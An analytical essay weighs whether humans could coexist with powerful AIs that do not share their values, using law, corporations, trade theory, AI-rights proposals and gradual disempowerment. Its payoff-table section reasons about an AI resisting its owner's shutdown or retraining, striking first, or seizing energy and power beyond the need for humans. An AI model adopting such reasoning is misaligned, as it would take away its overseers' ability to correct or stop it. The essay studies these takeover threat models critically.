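Hanson thinks law and competition, more than goodwill, keep workers from robbing retirees. He thinks they also keep the peace among companies and nations, which he calls "super-intelligent". If he is right, humans could live tolerably alongside AIs that don't share their values.

Carlsmith worries that laws might fail once AIs hold most of the force, and there is a precedent. In 1832 the US Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws did not apply on Cherokee land. Georgia ignored the ruling, and President Andrew Jackson did not enforce it. The Cherokee had a written constitution, a newspaper and good lawyers, but no army that could stop Georgia. In 1838 soldiers began forcing them west, and thousands died.

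AIs might want to keep the courts. *Against Coercion* (2026) argues that they would benefit from a legal order because it would protect them from each other as well as from humans. This is plausible if they have rivals of similar strength, but such an order would not necessarily protect humans too. Courts in the American South, for example, enforced contracts between slaveholders quite reliably, including contracts for the sale of enslaved people.

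### Living with corporations

Grace tests the usual argument for AI risk by putting corporations in place of AIs. Corporations pursue a goal, profit, that differs from what people want. They can do things no individual could, such as design an airliner, and they seek power. By the same reasoning, they would take control of the future and ruin it. Corporations cause serious problems, but few people think they will end humanity, so Grace concludes that the argument "proves too much about corporations".

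She suggests that corporations may be safe because they consist of humans, because they are not clever enough, or because they don't pursue their goals consistently. But then the argument about AI has to show that AI lacks these features. The first is probably the most important. A company that set out to poison a city's water would need the help of many employees, some of whom would have children at school there. A company staffed by AIs would not need those people's help.

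Corporations have also done worse things than the comparison suggests. The Dutch company that conquered the Banda Islands and the English company that took control of Bengal both had shareholders, but their victims were not among them and could not vote for the governments that chartered the companies. The British Parliament could restrain the English company, and it took over the company's Indian territories in 1858. So corporations seem safest for people whose work they need or who can change the laws they operate under. Humans are in that position now, but AI might weaken it.

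Grace also describes an obstacle that AIs might face and corporations do not. If the money from an AI's work goes to its owner, the AI can't save up to buy influence, however clever it is. It might also have no vote and no right to own property, and few people might trust it. But the law could change. Ehrett (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood*, points out that law develops by analogy, and lawyers could base a case for AI personhood on the rights business corporations already have.

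### Wolves, jellyfish and plankton

Optimists also look to nature, where stronger species usually coexist with weaker ones in one of three ways. In *mutualism*, both sides benefit. Ethiopian wolves walk among grazing gelada monkeys and mostly leave the young geladas alone, although these would be easy prey. Vivek Venkataraman and colleagues reported in 2015 that the wolves caught rodents in 67 per cent of their attempts among the monkeys, but in only 25 per cent elsewhere. In *conflict avoidance*, each side could hurt the other but is better off staying away, as swimmers stay away from jellyfish. In *indifference*, the stronger species ignores the weaker one, as most people ignore plankton.

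The optimists add that greater ability makes avoidance and cooperation easier as well as killing, so it is no reason by itself to expect killing. That is true, but whether the outcome is peaceful depends on what the stronger party needs. The wolves gain something from the monkeys that they can't easily get elsewhere, and people seldom need to go where jellyfish live. Indifference doesn't ensure safety either, since Stephen Hawking's engineer is indifferent to the ants in the valley he floods. The number of species that people leave alone is also a poor base rate, because most of them have nothing that people want, whereas humans and AIs would both have uses for electricity and land.

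### Why people don't trade with ants

Mutualism between humans and AIs would probably take the form of trade. A common objection is that people don't trade with ants. In *We Don't Trade With Ants*, Grace (2023) answers that ants could do a lot of useful work, such as cleaning the inside of pipes or carrying glue to a crack in a wall. She estimates that a million ants eat about two kilograms of food a day, or around three dollars' worth of sugar. For five dollars a day, they could probably keep the floor of a small cafeteria clean, while a human cleaner costs about 35 dollars an hour.

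Grace thinks people don't hire ants because people can't tell ants what to do or promise them anything in return. Even a message as simple as "there will be honey in the garden once you have all left the kitchen" would benefit both sides, and nobody would have to buy poison. Humans and AIs can already exchange much more complicated messages.

One commenter on *Comparative Advantage and AI*, a LessWrong post, suggests that people could offer mosquitoes stored cattle blood in return for never biting anyone, which might be cheaper than exterminating them. Another replies that people may soon be able to kill every mosquito, and might do it even if they could make such a bargain.

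The ant comparison is a poor argument against trade, but rejecting it gives people only limited comfort. Ants can get into places that people can't, and Grace concedes that humans may eventually be less useful to AIs than ants would be to us if we could talk to them. She expects people to remain useful for some niche tasks for a while, since an AI could become very powerful before it could do everything that people do.

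### Bread, designs and land

Trade can continue even when one side is better at everything. Suppose an AI and a human can each spend an hour making either designs or bread.

| | Designs in an hour | Loaves in an hour | Designs given up for each loaf |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 100 | 50 | 2 |
| Human | 1 | 2 | ½ |

The AI is 100 times as good as the human at designing and 25 times as good at baking. But in the time each takes to bake a loaf, the AI could make two designs and the human only half a design, so the human has a *comparative advantage* in baking. Suppose they exchange one loaf for one design. In an hour, the human could make one design, or bake two loaves and exchange them for two designs. The AI gains too, because it makes those two designs in 72 seconds, while baking the two loaves would have taken it 144.

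If she bakes for eight hours a day and sells all 16 loaves to the AI, she saves it just under ten minutes, in which it can make 16 more designs. Suppose the field that grows her food could instead hold solar panels that run a second copy of the AI for an hour a day. The copy would make 100 designs, so the AI would gain more from the field than from the baker. She would still have a comparative advantage in baking, but nobody would have a commercial reason to keep her fed.

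If the baker owns the field, she can rent it to the AI for more than she ever earned from bread, and live well as long as enough land elsewhere still grows food. If she is a tenant, her landlord will soon get a better offer from the AI. Her protection now depends on owning the land and on courts that uphold her title, and her skill at baking no longer matters much.

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, reach a similar conclusion about which resource is scarce. An AI is unlikely to be short of time, because it can copy itself, but the copies need chips and electricity. If chips are scarce, it makes sense for an AI to pay people to do other work, because people don't consume chips. If energy is scarce, people use up what the AI wants, and it has a strong incentive to take the power supply and "let humans starve in the dark". A more capable AI might, they add, make energy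 plentiful again by building fusion reactors, but people would have to survive until then.

*On Comparative Advantage and AGI* explains that comparative advantage also does not determine wages. It shows which task each party should do to produce the most in total, but the pay for that task could be too little to live on. Horses could still do useful work after the car was invented, but their number in Europe has fallen by about 90 per cent since 1890. Samuel Butler predicted before this decline that machines would treat people as people treat horses.

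Another LessWrong commenter notes that the theorem compares trade with being left alone, not with robbery. Both trade and robbery happened in North America. The French around the Great Lakes needed Native hunters to supply beaver pelts and Native allies to fight the British. Richard White's *The Middle Ground* (1991) describes how the two sides intermarried and worked out shared customs, even for dealing with murders. After the War of 1812, Americans wanted the region for farms and no longer needed its people as hunters or allies, so trade no longer gave them much protection. Over the next thirty years, the United States moved many of them west of the Mississippi.

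### Giving AIs something to lose

Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, think the law could make peaceful trade more likely. Under current law, an AI is its owner's property. If the owner finds that the AI has the wrong goals, the owner will want to switch it off or retrain it, and the AI will want to prevent this. They illustrate the conflict with invented payoffs.

| | The AI attacks | The AI leaves humans alone |
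|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AI 0 |
| Humans leave the AI alone | Humans 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other side does. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*: both sides attack and get 1,000 each, though each would have got 3,000 if neither had attacked. A treaty would not solve the problem, since nobody would be left to enforce it in court after a successful attack. But courts can enforce small bargains, such as a new vaccine in return for some computing time. If each bargain is worth 3 to each side, 1,667 of them are worth more than the 5,000 that a side could get by attacking.

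Salib and Goldstein would let AIs make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them. They would not give AIs a right to privacy, to improve themselves or to copy themselves freely. An AI with property would have something to lose, so courts could deter it with fines. An AI that expects its owner to shut it down anyway has little reason to fear further punishment.

The model leaves out the chance that the arrangement will end. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting later gains would generally just mean more bargains were needed, but that holds only if the discount is tiny. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance after each bargain that trade will end, the two sides can expect 1,000 bargains, worth 3,000 to each, and attacking is again more attractive. With these payoffs, the chance would have to be below 0.06 per cent. The figures are invented, so this doesn't refute the proposal, but it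 shows how much the proposal depends on both sides expecting to keep trading for a long time. Even when trade is worth more than attacking, a side that expects an attack should still attack first. This is one reason Salib and Goldstein want to grant the rights early, as a sign of good faith.

A 1999 review found about twice as many studies supporting the idea that trade promotes peace as opposing it. But some countries have gone to war despite trading heavily with each other, as Britain and Germany did in 1914.

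The proposal also works only for AIs of moderate power. A weak AI poses little threat, and one that could defeat people with almost no losses and had no use for them would ignore the incentive. In that case, Salib and Goldstein write, "We are dead either way." Even a less powerful AI might accept peace only on terms that left people with little. In another of Salib and Goldstein's examples, a war would destroy a fifth of all resources and either side would be equally likely to win. Each side therefore expects 40 per cent from fighting, and both can gain from peace by sharing the fifth that war would destroy. If the AI had a 95 per cent chance of winning and the war would destroy only 1 per cent, it would accept nothing less than about 94 per cent, leaving people with about 6 per cent at most.

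Property rights would also remove the obstacle Grace described, which is that an AI can't save up if it owns nothing. Salib and Goldstein recognise that a moderately powerful AI could use its earnings to become powerful enough that it no longer needs people. They suggest forbidding AIs to buy weapons or political influence and punishing violations severely. This would help only while courts could still punish the AI.

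Two later papers differ on how secure an AI's rights should be. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) answers critics who fear that rights would prevent people from shutting down a dangerous system. It argues that courts already balance one right against another, and that an AI could have rights and still be shut down after a fair legal process. *Against Coercion* proposes that an AI have an inalienable right to its weights (the numbers, produced by training, that make up the model) and to the computers it needs. The first proposal is safer for people if an AI turns out to be dangerous, but an AI that expected the ruling to go against it would still have a reason to resist. The second is meant to remove that reason, and would require people to give up much of their control.

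### Losing influence without a takeover

Even if AIs never attacked anyone or broke a law, humans could lose control. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue roughly as follows:

1. Economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these systems can't work without human labour and thought.
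2. AI will take over more of this work, because companies and governments that use it will outcompete those that don't.
3. The systems will then have less reason to serve people, whose strikes, votes and purchases will carry less weight.
4. A loss in one area will make losses elsewhere more likely. For example, companies that profit from replacing workers can use the money to influence laws and public opinion.
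5. People may eventually be unable to affect what happens, or even to secure what they need to live.

In the United States, wages and other payments for labour have made up about 60 per cent of the economy for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent. Kulveit and colleagues describe two outcomes. In the milder one, people stay rich but control a shrinking share of an economy that mostly serves AIs. In the worse one, AIs outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, as happened to the baker who rented her field.

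Something similar happened to the Merovingian kings of the Franks. The mayor of the palace began as the manager of the royal household, and over the seventh century the mayors took over more and more of the government. Einhard, a ninth-century courtier who served the family that replaced the Merovingians, wrote that the last kings sat on the throne and gave ambassadors the answers they had been told to give, though he probably exaggerated. In 751 the mayor, Pepin, asked the pope whether a man without power should have the title of king. The pope said he should not, and Pepin sent the king to a monastery. The case fits the concern in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that people could keep formal authority after losing any real influence.

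*Position* (2026) compares the future to countries that depend on oil revenue. A government that gets its money from oil, or from taxes on AI, depends less on its citizens' work and may stop listening to them. *Position* says that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, but this isn't true of Saudi Arabia or Oman. Both have spent much of their oil money on their citizens while giving them little say in government, which suggests that people can lose political influence without losing their income. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one, which supports the paper's advice to pass a tax on AI before governments stop needing their citizens.

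The process might begin while people still appear to be doing the work. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) predicts that people will first compete against teams of humans and AI assistants. If these teams win because they are faster, but their work reflects their human members' values less well, important work could drift away from what people want before AIs replace anyone.

*How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes corporations that humans own and AIs run. It answers the worry that such corporations would speed all this up by saying that the profits from automation will have to go somewhere in any case. That is fair, but who keeps any influence depends greatly on whether the profits go to a few shareholders, to everyone or to the AIs themselves.

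Jedlička (2026) makes the most general objection in *Why do we need social singularity?*. He argues that these scenarios include feedback that worsens the trend but none that slows it, and that they show society sliding towards disaster with hardly any opposition. Real people would notice, form movements and fight over AI, perhaps before the most advanced systems existed. He compares this to a bank run, in which customers who merely expect a bank to fail can make it fail. The result might be safer or more violent than a gradual decline, but it probably wouldn't be smooth. Kulveit and colleagues consider resistance but expect competition to defeat those who resist.

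Workers have resisted machines effectively before. In 1830 farm labourers across southern England smashed the threshing machines that were taking their winter work. The courts hanged 19 of them and transported hundreds to Australia, but many farmers did not bring the machines back for years. The labourers had some power over the farmers, who still needed them to bring in the harvest. People who opposed AI after it had learned to do nearly all their work would lack that power, so Jedlička's objection is strongest if they act early.
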